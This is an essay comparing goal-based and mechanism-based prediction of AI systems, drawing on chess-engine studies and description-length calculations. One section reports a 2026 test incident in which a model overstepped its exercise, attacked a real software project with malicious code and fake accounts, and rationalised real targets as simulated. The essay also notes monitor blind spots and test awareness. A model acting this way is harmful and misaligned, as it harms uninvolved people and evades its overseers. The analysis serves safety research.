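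Even if the proofs worked, they wouldn't give us a capability threshold, because universality doesn't come in degrees and even a system as simple as Rule 110 has it. Azadi also denies that any AI system, however complex, can have genuine agency, even though the three conditions for autonomy don't exclude computer programs.

### Running a copy

A forecaster can often predict what software will do by running a copy, without shortcuts or an understanding of how it works. Given the same inputs, the copy does what the original does, apart from any randomness, and takes about as much computation to run. This holds for both Rule 110 and a language model with billions of parameters.

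The cost of running a copy rises with the computing power a system uses, but only in proportion to the cost of running the system itself. A company that can afford to run an AI agent once can usually afford to run it twice, however capable the agent is. An outsider without access to the program can't run a copy, even if the system is weak.

Running the copy with less computing power to save money can make the forecast less accurate. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A test with little computing power may therefore poorly predict what the same agent will do with more. The copy also has to finish before the original acts, which it can't do if both start together and run at the same speed. Developers can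 avoid this problem by testing a model before they release it.

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a single run shows only one thing the model might do. Repeated runs show how often it does each thing, but ruling out rare behaviour takes a great many of them. If a model doesn't fail in 1,000 independent runs, we can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. But a model that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about three million runs without a failure.

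### Replaying an attack

AISI used copies in this way after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, in a cybersecurity exercise, it asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

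In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) examined why the model had done this. According to the Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

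This information didn't reduce how often the model attacked. When the researchers asked, it often agreed that attacking would be harmful, but it attacked anyway when they let it continue. In its written reasoning, it often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never gave an invalid argument that a target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found similar inconsistencies in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

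The model's stated judgement would therefore have been a poor predictor of its behaviour. Reading its reasoning might not have helped either, since Anthropic acknowledged that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the attack because the reasoning made it look legitimate. Running the model again was much more informative. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the original record, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 percent of the time.

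These replays predict what the model does from that point but don't explain why. AISI says the written reasoning isn't enough to establish what drove the model's actions, and that finding out would take further experiments and more information about its training. AISI also doesn't know whether the same inconsistencies would appear outside cybersecurity tests.

### When a copy is a poor guide

For the replays, the researchers already had a record of how the model had reached the point of attacking. Most forecasters have no such record, and nobody could have had this one before July. An agent's behaviour depends on what its users ask, what websites return and what other people do, and a forecaster can't learn any of this from a copy of the agent.

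The problem gets worse the longer the agent interacts with the world. Suppose a copy has a 99 percent chance of matching the original at each step, and the two diverge after any mismatch. The copy will match the original throughout a ten-step task about 90 percent of the time, but throughout a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time. It may still show what the agent usually does, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. To do better, the forecaster would also have to simulate the agent's surroundings, which may take far more computation than running the agent.

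A copy can also cause the harm the forecaster is trying to predict. AISI's exercise was meant to measure what the model could do, but it affected real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside company had built the tests, and the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Cutting the connection would make such tests safer but less like the conditions in which people use the models.

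A more capable model may notice the difference between a test and real use. In April 2026, after testing whether several models would sabotage safety research, AISI said it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew it was a test. The October results have the same problem. Some newer models attacked less often than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. If the models recognised the tests, copies of them could behave well in every replay and then attack in real use. The forecast would be wrong even though the copies were accurate, because the inputs in the replays differed from those in real use.

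This is a better reason than irreducibility to think that mechanism-based prediction gets harder as systems become more capable. More capable agents can take on longer tasks, do more damage in a test and are probably better at recognising one. But this supports goal-based prediction less than it seems to, because a model that recognises tests can also mislead people about its goals. Forecasters who know the goal in some other way would have an advantage.

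### Explaining the parts

A forecaster who understood how a model worked could predict its behavior without recreating every input or letting it do anything dangerous. For example, if researchers could find the part of Mythos 5 that led it to treat real targets as simulated, they could work out which other situations would cause the same error. Interpretability research aims to find such parts.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram is pessimistic about how far this can go. In one experiment, he looked for a cellular automaton whose pattern would survive for exactly 40 steps and then die out. He started with a rule that did nothing, changed one of its 27 entries at random, discarded the change if it moved the lifetime further from 40, and repeated this until he succeeded. Different sequences of changes led to different rules, and none had a clear procedure for reaching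 40 steps, only complicated behaviour that happened to last the right length of time.

In another experiment, Wolfram used a grid in which each cell could follow either of two rules, and the aim was a pattern that lasted 50 steps. Putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place was a simple solution that anyone could understand, but random changes usually led to something much more complicated. Wolfram thinks that training a neural network is similar, and he expects researchers to explain limited parts of what a trained network does but not to find a general account of it.

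His examples are tiny, and he selected them for a single result. A language model has to handle an enormous variety of text, which may favour reusable parts that people can recognise. Interpretability researchers have found some. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. Before the model started the second line of a couplet, it had activated its internal representation of "rabbit", a word that would complete the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Someone who could read the representation could therefore predict the end of the line before the model had written any of it.

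Explanations like this were slow to produce. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits its method revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reported that the method gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

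Checking records of what models have done takes much less work than explaining the mechanism behind it. In its review of the four cybersecurity incidents in September 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents that were as serious. If people spent three hours explaining one short prompt from each of those 9.2 million transcripts, they would need nearly 14,000 working years. AI systems could greatly reduce that time by writing the explanations, but someone would then have to check them. Searches of records can also miss incidents. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a group of records in which the models had internet access, including one of the four incidents.

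## How the question asked moves the crossover

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he can mean by saying that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he picks whatever looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. But he expects Kasparov to win if they play each other, and this prediction could turn out to be wrong.

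His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He has no idea which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident enough of arriving that he gets into the car. He doesn't need to know where in the city they start, only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

Predicting from goals differs from an ordinary shortcut, which also works for the intermediate steps. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over every minute, we can work out that it will show heads after 100 minutes and, by the same reasoning, tails after 37. Yudkowsky's reasoning about the airport predicts the driver's destination but none of the turns, so the same forecaster does well using goals on one question and badly on the other. Yudkowsky's 2008 conditions for calling something an optimiser also rely on this contrast.

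The end is easier to predict because the question about it is coarse. In another essay, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky points out that someone playing Deep Blue can easily predict that the final position will be a win for Deep Blue, but not which position it will be. Both questions are about the same moment. Coarse questions about the steps along the way can be easy too. Dennett says we can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use in a speech, but we may still be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against his party.

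### Forty perfect moves

Kasparov and the driver both make mistakes, but a simple calculation shows that a player's moves needn't become predictable, however good the player gets.

Suppose a program plays chess perfectly from a position it can certainly win, and wins in 40 moves. At each turn it has 30 legal moves. Three of them are equally good, and some detail of its code determines which of the three it plays. We can score a forecaster by how many bits of correction they need to get from their forecast to what happened. A forecaster who knows only the program's goal, but can work out the best moves, has to treat the three as equally likely. Over the game they lose

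40 × log₂ 3 ≈ 63 bits

on the moves, and nothing on the result. Their chance of guessing every move is about one in 12 billion billion. A forecaster with a copy of the program loses nothing on either question.

Knowing the goal still helps a lot, since someone who knew only the rules would lose 40 × log₂ 30, or about 196 bits, on the moves. Capability helps as well. Suppose a weaker program plays one of the three best moves 80 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from the other 27. A forecaster who knows this loses about 118 bits. The loss falls to 63 bits as the program becomes perfect, but the program can't improve beyond that, so the copy is still 63 bits better.

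The 63-bit loss depends on there being three good moves at every turn. If there were only one, the forecaster would lose nothing. Dennett suggests that a typical position has perhaps half a dozen moves with some merit. If all six were equally likely, the loss would be about 103 bits.

The copy's perfect score also depends on the program not choosing at random. If the program chose randomly among the three moves, the copy would need the same random numbers to predict any better than the goal. Some real programs choose partly at random. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) explains that Stockfish does this when set to play below full strength. In 100,000 games between chess programs ("engines"), nearly every game had a different sequence of moves from move 15 to move 20.

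The calculation also favored prediction from the goal by leaving out the work of finding the best moves. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) describes how an engine builds a tree of possible moves and replies to a set depth, then chooses the move that leads to the best position if both sides play well. With 30 moves at each turn, looking six turns ahead gives 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. Engines skip most of these, but a forecaster who wants to deduce the move from the goal still has to do much the same search, while predicting that the engine will win takes almost no work.

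A neural network can choose a strong chess move without searching, but it usually learns to do this from games produced by search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself, in which Leela examined about 600 positions before each move. One of their small networks matched Leela's move in 58.5 percent of test positions and correctly predicted the game's result (win, draw or loss) in 89 percent. They note that no network could reach 100 percent, partly because some positions have several best moves and Leela's play in these games is somewhat random.

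### Engines as predictors of people

We have no copy of a human chess player to run, but we can test how well assuming good play predicts the player's moves. An engine such as Stockfish looks for the move most likely to win, so we can use its choice to predict what someone who wants to win will do.

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using games from the website Lichess. They sorted players into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site is about 1500. For each band they took 10,000 games, dropped the opening moves and any moves made in a rush, and compared engines' choices with the players' moves. Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 percent of moves, depending on the players and on how far ahead it searched. The best version of Leela matched 46 percent.

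They then trained their own networks, called Maia, to predict human moves. Each learned from 12 million games by players in one band and did best on players close to that band. The most accurate matched 52.9 percent of moves. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, later replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. They compared it with strong versions of the two engines, with these results:

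| Players' rating | Stockfish | Leela | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

Stockfish's accuracy rises fairly smoothly with the skill of the players. In the 2020 study, the version that searched furthest was about five percentage points more accurate for 1900-rated players than for 1100-rated ones, with no sudden jump. Leela's pattern was less clear. In 2020 its accuracy hardly changed with the players' ratings, and one version matched 40 percent of moves at 1100, 1500 and 1900.

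Using a stronger engine as the forecaster didn't reliably help. Three versions of Stockfish that differed a good deal in strength were almost equally accurate, and one that searched to depth 5 did worse than one that searched to depth 1. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela also chose the same move as each other in only 47 percent of positions. Both were trying to win and both were very good at it, so knowing those two facts about one of them would not have told us its move. (Some of the disagreements may have been mistakes, and others may have been between equally good moves.)

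Maia-2's lead over Stockfish shrinks from 15 points among the weakest players in the table to 9 among the strongest. This doesn't show that a crossover between mechanism and goals is approaching, because Maia is neither a mechanistic model nor a pure goal model. It learned which moves people make in which positions, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that it doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind them. The people it learned from were mostly trying to win, which affects its predictions, but it also learned their habits and mistakes. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia search ahead like an ordinary engine, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points. The comparison shows that a record of how people play predicts their moves better than the assumption that they play well, and that this advantage shrinks as people play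 better.

The newest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1 percent of moves. Monroe and colleagues think weak players are simple to model but so inconsistent that accuracy levels off at around 50 percent. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to work out, and a larger network helped several times more with them than with weak players. Monroe and colleagues don't know whether the highest possible accuracy keeps rising with skill or falls above a rating of about 2600, as their own network's accuracy does.

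### Means, changes and errors

Besides the next action and the final result, a forecaster may want to know how a system will get its result and what else it will affect on the way, how it will respond if its environment changes, and when it will make a mistake. The two methods compare differently on each:

| Question | Working from the goal | Working from the mechanism | What greater capability does to the forecast from the goal |
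|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Narrows the choice to good actions, which may take a search to find | Exact, given a copy and its inputs | Removes mistakes, but makes good actions harder to find |
| Final result | Cheap, and reliable if the system can overcome what stands in its way | Has to follow the system and its surroundings to the end | Makes it more reliable against the same obstacles |
| Means and side effects | Rules out means that would clearly fail | Can show the means, if the forecaster can recreate the situation | Often leaves more means that would work |
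| Response to a changed environment | Good if the goal is right and the system can adapt | Needs a new calculation or run for the new conditions | Makes it more reliable, because the system adapts better |
| Errors | Predicts none, unless the forecaster adds the system's limits | Can find them in advance | Makes errors rarer, and moves them to harder tasks |

Greater capability most clearly makes goals less useful for prediction when the question is what means a system will use. If the friend driving to the airport knows only one route, a passenger who has made the trip before can predict every turn. A friend who knows the whole city will take whichever route is clear, so the turns are harder to predict even though a late arrival is less likely. We can also infer little from the goal about side effects, such as whether the friend will speed or cut through a quiet street. This matters most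 when the means cause the harm. For example, Mythos 5's task was to retrieve some data, and nobody could have predicted from that task that it would attack a real software project.

Goals predict a system's behaviour much better when the environment changes. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) explains why by distinguishing a system's inner environment (what it is made of and how it is organised) from its outer environment (its surroundings). If a system is well adapted, we can often predict its behaviour from its goal and its outer environment while assuming very little about what is inside. For example, we can predict that many animals in a snowy landscape will be white, knowing only that they are often hostile to each other, find each other by sight, and have adapted to where they live.

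Simon's economic example is a firm that has to pay a new sales tax. We can work through a simple case with invented figures. A firm makes a product for $20 and sells 100 − *p* of them a day at a price of *p* dollars. If it pays a tax of *t* dollars on each one, its daily profit is

(*p* − 20 − *t*)(100 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* = (120 + *t*)/2. Without a tax, the best price is $60. With a tax of $10, it is $65. If we know that the firm maximises its profit, we can predict the new price without knowing who sets prices or how.

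But suppose the firm sets its price by tripling its costs. Without the tax this also gives $60, so the firm maximises its profit and nobody could tell from the price how the firm chose it. If the firm counts the tax as a cost, the rule gives $90 once the tax is in place, and the forecast from the goal is wrong by $25. A forecaster who knew the rule would have got it right. Something similar happened with the CoinRun agent when researchers moved the coin, but that forecaster attributed the wrong goal to the agent, whereas the firm may want as much profit as possible and not know how to get it.

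Simon expects this because, he says, a system's inner properties "show through" when it can't adapt perfectly. A bridge in normal use is just a level surface for vehicles, and we learn how strong its materials are when someone overloads it. We learn little about an electric motor that reverses on command until someone wants it to reverse faster than it can. *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of the same book, applies the idea to people. To the extent that people adapt well, their behaviour mostly reflects their surroundings and goals, and reveals only a few of their inner limits.

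A system's mechanism shapes its behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't reveal it. *Models of Environment* (2016) reads Simon as saying that a system's inner structure stays the same across environments, so it is relevant to explaining the system's behaviour in all of them. The firm was already setting its price by tripling its costs before the tax. A forecaster could ignore that rule only because the conditions happened to suit it.

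A forecaster who assumes that a chess player always finds the best move will never predict a blunder. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested whether a network could predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the moves in their test set were blunders, so a forecaster who never predicted one would be right half the time. Their best network was right 71.7 percent of the time, using the position and information such as the players' ratings and the time left on their clocks. Like Maia, it learned from records of play rather than from anyone's brain, but it shows that errors can be partly predictable even when knowing the goal doesn't help predict them.

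More capable systems make fewer errors on the same tasks because those tasks are further from their limits. Harder tasks still reveal their mechanism, much as a heavier load reveals the materials of a stronger bridge. How well goals predict a system therefore depends on how hard its task is relative to its ability, and people tend to give more capable systems harder tasks.

### Whether results have a threshold of their own

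A defender of the capability threshold can accept all this and limit the claim to final results. People who worry about powerful AI care more about whether it would get what it wanted than about its exact steps. Forecasting success also takes so little calculation that forecasters with very different computers can all do it. So perhaps, above some level of capability, everyone who knows a system's goal can predict its results.

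One difficulty is that even systems with very little capability sometimes produce predictable results. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that if he sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He regards this as an ordinary feature of control systems. If a thermostat already passes the threshold, passing it would be weak evidence of capability.

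Another commenter says that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers. As with the rock on the rugged slope and the coarse versions of cellular automata, we can predict this broad result from the mechanism with little calculation, so we don't need a goal. Someone with accurate probabilities for both players' moves in every chess position could also predict that Kasparov wins, by simulating thousands of games and counting the wins. One reply therefore goes too far in arguing that Kasparov is different because knowing the probability of each of his moves would not be enough to predict that he wins. But the simulation would take an enormous amount of information and calculation, which the goal makes unnecessary.

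The bigger difficulty is that a chess result depends on both players. Tang and colleagues say that a lead of 200 rating points gives the stronger player a win rate of about 75 percent. The standard Elo formula for the average score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where *d* is the difference in ratings. This gives 76 percent for a lead of 200 points, 91 percent for 400 and 99 percent for 800. The result gets more predictable as the difference grows, without a jump anywhere, and the player's own rating doesn't appear in the formula.

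Monroe and colleagues tested two versions of Leela, a chess engine far above human level, against each other, one with their new network and one with an older network. In 2,000 games at the fastest of three speeds, the new version won 846, lost 223 and drew 931. Predicting that the stronger engine would win because that was its goal would have been right 42 percent of the time, while always predicting a draw would have been right 47 percent of the time. Even a forecaster who knew these frequencies exactly would have had an average log loss of about 1.39 bits per game, compared with 1.58 for one who thought a win, a draw and a loss equally likely. The games began from deliberately unbalanced openings, so taking the opening into account would probably have improved the forecasts. When the engines had four times as long to think, draws rose to 52 percent. The same engines would beat almost any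 human nearly every time, so how well their goal predicts the result depends on whom they play.

The defender can reply by choosing a fixed task without an opponent, such as getting to the airport by a certain time. As drivers improve, their chance of arriving on time approaches 100 percent, so anyone who knows their goal can predict that they will achieve it. A passenger who needs to be right 95 percent of the time can rely on the goal once drivers succeed that often, regardless of the passenger's computing power, while one who needs to be right 99.9 percent of the time has to wait for better drivers. For a given task and standard of accuracy, there is therefore a level of capability above which knowing the goal is enough for any forecaster.

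However, a prediction based on the driver's goal can be good enough without being better than one based on mechanism. A forecaster who could run an accurate simulation of the driver and the city would also foresee the few late arrivals, so the only advantage of using the goal would be that it takes less computation. How much that matters depends on how much the computing and a missed flight would each cost.

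## Calculating the crossover from description length and compute

To choose between a forecast that takes little computation but is sometimes wrong and one that takes much more but is always right, a forecaster needs to measure errors and computation in the same unit. Bits can serve for both. If we also measure the length of each model in bits, we can calculate the point at which a system's goal predicts it better than its mechanism does, and see what moves that point.

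### Paying for the model and its errors

In the forty-move chess game, the forecaster who knew only the program's goal lost about 63 bits on the moves, while the one with a copy of the program lost nothing. That comparison left out how much each had to know beforehand. The rules and aim of chess fit on a few pages, but a chess program can be millions of bits long.

*Two-part description length* counts both costs. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. For some data *x* and a set of candidate models *H*, it is

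*L*(*x*) = min [*L*(*H*) − log₂ *P*(*x* | *H*)],

where the minimum is over the models, *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state a model, and *P*(*x* | *H*) is the probability that the model gave to what happened. The second term is the cost of correcting the model's errors. If a model gave an event a probability of one in eight, the correction costs 3 bits when the event happens. If the model was certain of it, the correction costs nothing.

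Suppose the chess program takes a million more bits to state than the rules and the goal. For a single game, the goal gives a much shorter total description. But a copy of the program saves 63 bits per game, so its total becomes shorter after about 16,000 games. Which model is better therefore depends on how much behaviour the forecaster wants to predict. It also depends on whether the forecaster already has the program, since its description then doesn't need to be counted.

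These totals don't yet include computing time. Finzi and colleagues account for it by limiting the observer to programs that finish within a set number of steps. Raising the limit never makes the best description longer, because every earlier program is still allowed. Lowering it can make a pattern look like noise. For example, a pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a much longer string of bits. An observer with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility, then describe the string in about as many bits as the key and the generator's short program contain. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, an observer limited to polynomial time needs almost as many bits as the string itself.

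Their other example is the Game of Life, where an observer with limited computing power faces much the same choice as Dennett's forecaster did.

A time limit treats all computing below it as free and all computing above it as impossible. A compute price is more flexible. It is the number of bits, λ, that a forecaster would accept in exchange for saving one unit of computing, so that

total cost = length of the model + corrections + λ × computing.

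The crossover for a given forecaster is where the goal and the mechanism have the same total cost.

### Agents and devices in a grid world

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses probabilities to compare two ways of describing a system. One corresponds to Dennett's physical stance and describes the system as a "device", which maps its inputs and past actions directly to its next action. The other corresponds to his intentional stance and describes the system as an "agent", which has a utility function and mostly takes the actions that maximize it.

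An observer doesn't know in advance which device or which agent to consider, so Orseau and colleagues use a "mixture" of each. This is an average of the probabilities that all the models of one kind gave to the system's behaviour, weighted by how plausible each model was beforehand. Write *M*_d for the device average and *M*_g for the agent average. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

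*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

They first discuss informal cases. Newton's laws directly predict the curve a thrown stone follows, which "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state.

The experiments used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on what was in front of it and on its last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) fixed rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. It took one of the best moves towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. The mixture averaged over the goals and values of ε.

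The table gives the description length of several paths under each mixture, in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and shorter lengths are better.

| The triangle's path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if the goal can change |
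| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

A lead of *d* nats means odds of *e*^*d* to 1, so the direct path favours an agent by about 940 to 1 and the roundabout path by about 98,000 to 1. The roundabout path is the stronger evidence of a goal even though it took nearly twice as long as necessary, so the test doesn't measure how well the triangle performed. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon made up for the wasted steps. A long path also gives the two descriptions more steps on which to differ.

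For the path with two destinations, the better description depends on which goals the observer considers. If the observer assumes a fixed goal, the agent description does worse than the device description by about 28 nats. If the observer allows the goal to change occasionally, the agent description does better by about 34 nats, even though the triangle's behaviour is the same.

The description that wins the comparison can also predict poorly. The test gives a 92 percent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device. But treating all four moves as equally likely at every step would take 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6 nats, which is less than either description takes.

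These results don't directly compare a goal with a mechanism. An experimenter could dictate the triangle's path, so a script may have produced its moves. "Device" only means a simple reactive rule, which may or may not fit those moves. A forecaster with the script would have predicted every path without error.

The agent mixture also contained only four goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) place no such restriction on goals in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event it is trying to bring about, and prove that every system has at least one such description, although it may be trivial. They also prove that a description of this kind can make a system's behaviour the only optimal one exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. Any deterministic system can be described as believing that a single departure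 from what it actually does would make success impossible. A system that acts randomly mixes several fixed behaviours, and if the mixture is optimal then each of them is too, so the mixture can't be the only optimal behaviour.

McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to attempts to detect agents from their behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues'. Since goals and mechanisms can account for the same deterministic behaviour, we have to compare them by how long their descriptions are and how much compute it takes to use them. McGregor and colleagues' framework doesn't determine which descriptions are better, but they suspect that the answer has to do with limits on reasoning.

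### Who pays for planning

Orseau and colleagues also consider every device that a computer could run. They give each program a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the weights ignore running time, the comparison with agents becomes much less interesting, because a planner, which takes a goal and works out the best action, is itself a program. If the planner is 2,000 bits long, adding it to any description of an agent gives a description of a device. The advantage of the goal-based description can therefore never exceed about 2,000 bits, however capable the agent is and however long anyone watches it.

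The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce the observed behaviour. A device that contains a planner is therefore penalised for the time it spends planning. But Orseau and colleagues point out that their agents aren't. They find an agent's best action with the Bellman equation, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards, and they don't count the time needed to solve it. A device would be penalised for the same calculation, so everything might end up looking like an agent.

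They suggest correcting for this by penalising agents more, for example by counting every bit of the goal twice. This is rough, because the length of a goal is a poor guide to how much planning it requires. Once someone knows the rules, "win at noughts and crosses" is about as long as "win at chess", but finding the best move in chess takes far more computation. It would be fairer to penalise a forecaster for all the computing they do, whether planning or simulating.

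This could change the verdict on another of their examples. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays at a high level without searching ahead. Length alone strongly favors describing the network by its goal, because "it wants to win at Go" is very short, while a description of its mechanism would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. But predicting its next move from the goal requires searching for a good move or training another network, while someone who already has the network only needs to run it once.

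Orseau and colleagues mention that the starting weights could also depend on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. Two observers who had seen exactly the same behaviour would then assign different probabilities to something being an agent.

### An agent with four actions

We can calculate a crossover for a simple case with invented figures. An agent has four possible actions at each step, and one of them is best for its goal. Stating the goal takes 100 bits and stating the agent's program takes 10,000, but the program predicts every action, including mistakes. The agent makes a mistake in a fraction *e* of its steps, and to someone who knows only the goal, the mistakes look random and evenly spread over the other three actions.

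For now, suppose that computing is free. The forecaster who uses the goal then pays

*H*(*e*) + *e* log₂ 3 bits per step, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

*H*(*e*) is the number of bits needed to specify whether the agent made a mistake, and log₂ 3 is the number needed to specify which one. If the agent errs in a tenth of its steps, the goal needs 0.627 bits per step to correct its predictions. The program takes 9,900 more bits to state, so it gives the shorter total description after 9,900 / 0.627, or about 15,800 steps. If the agent errs in one step in a hundred, the goal needs only 0.097 bits per step, and the program's description becomes shorter after about 102,000 steps.

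Greater reliability therefore keeps the goal-based description shorter for longer, but if computation isn't counted, the program-based description always becomes shorter eventually unless the agent never errs. If the mistakes are truly random, however, the program-based description has to encode them too, so the goal-based one stays 9,900 bits shorter permanently.

A goal is worth using only if it gives a shorter total description than both the mechanism and a model that treats every action as equally likely. When there are only a few steps to predict, comparing the goal with the mechanism alone can favor a goal that is useless for prediction. For an agent that picks among four actions at random, the goal model needs 2 bits per step, the most it can need at any error rate. Over 4,000 steps, that makes 8,100 bits including the goal, which is still less than the 10,000 bits for the program.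 Treating every action as equally likely would take only 8,000 bits.

Now suppose that computing has a price. Let *N* be the number of steps to predict, and let Δ be how many more bits per step it costs to simulate the agent than to work out its best action. The two methods cost the same when

*H*(*e*) + *e* log₂ 3 = 9,900/*N* + Δ.

If Δ is 0.2 bits, the goal is the better predictor in the long run only when the agent errs in fewer than about 2.4 percent of its steps. If Δ is 0.4 bits, that threshold rises to about 5.6 percent. Δ could double without any change in how well the agent performs, either because the forecaster's computing has become twice as expensive or because simulating the agent takes more work.

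The next table shows the highest error rate at which the goal is still the cheaper model:

| Steps to predict | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.2 bits | Δ = 0.4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19% | 24% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| No limit | 0 | 2.4% | 5.6% |

Over a long run, these thresholds are sharp because the bits needed per step change gradually with the error rate, but the small differences add up. For a forecaster predicting a million steps when Δ is 0.2 bits, using the goal takes about 36,800 fewer bits than using the program if the agent errs in 2 percent of its steps, but about 32,000 more if it errs in 3 percent.

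Planning can also take more compute than simulation, which makes Δ negative. This would probably be true for someone who had AlphaGo's network. If planning adds 0.2 bits more per step than simulation, the program has the lower total after at most 49,500 steps, even for an agent that never makes a mistake. There is then no long-run threshold at any level of performance.

Greater capability may also change Δ. More capable agents may take more compute to simulate, which would favour predicting from the goal. But if they have harder tasks, finding their best action will take more compute too. The example can't show which effect is larger, and it covers only predictions of the agent's exact actions. Predicting only whether the agent will succeed might take very little planning, which would move the crossover again.

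### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's measure includes the cost of planning from the start, by comparing how hard a goal is to state with how hard it is to achieve. Let π be the agent's policy, *U* a utility function, and ζ a prior, meaning the agent's beliefs about its environment before it has observed anything. The policy has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are some *U* and ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

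*C*(π′) ≥ *D*(ζ) + *C*(*U*) + *g*.

*C*, measured in bits, is the length of a program plus separately weighted terms for the time and memory needed to run it and to prepare it, as in training a neural network. Kosoy uses the logarithm of the time, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to *C* as writing down *n* bits. *D*(ζ) measures the complexity of the prior by comparing it with a standard prior that favours simple environments.

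To use invented figures again, suppose that the goal of winning at chess and the necessary beliefs about the game take 1,000 bits to state, and that a program needs at least 50,000 bits to play as well as a certain engine. The engine then has a *g* of at least 49,000. For noughts and crosses, the goal and beliefs might take 500 bits, and a program might need only 600 to play perfectly. A program that never loses might therefore have a *g* of only about 100, even though it is optimal, because achieving its goal takes hardly more bits than stating it.

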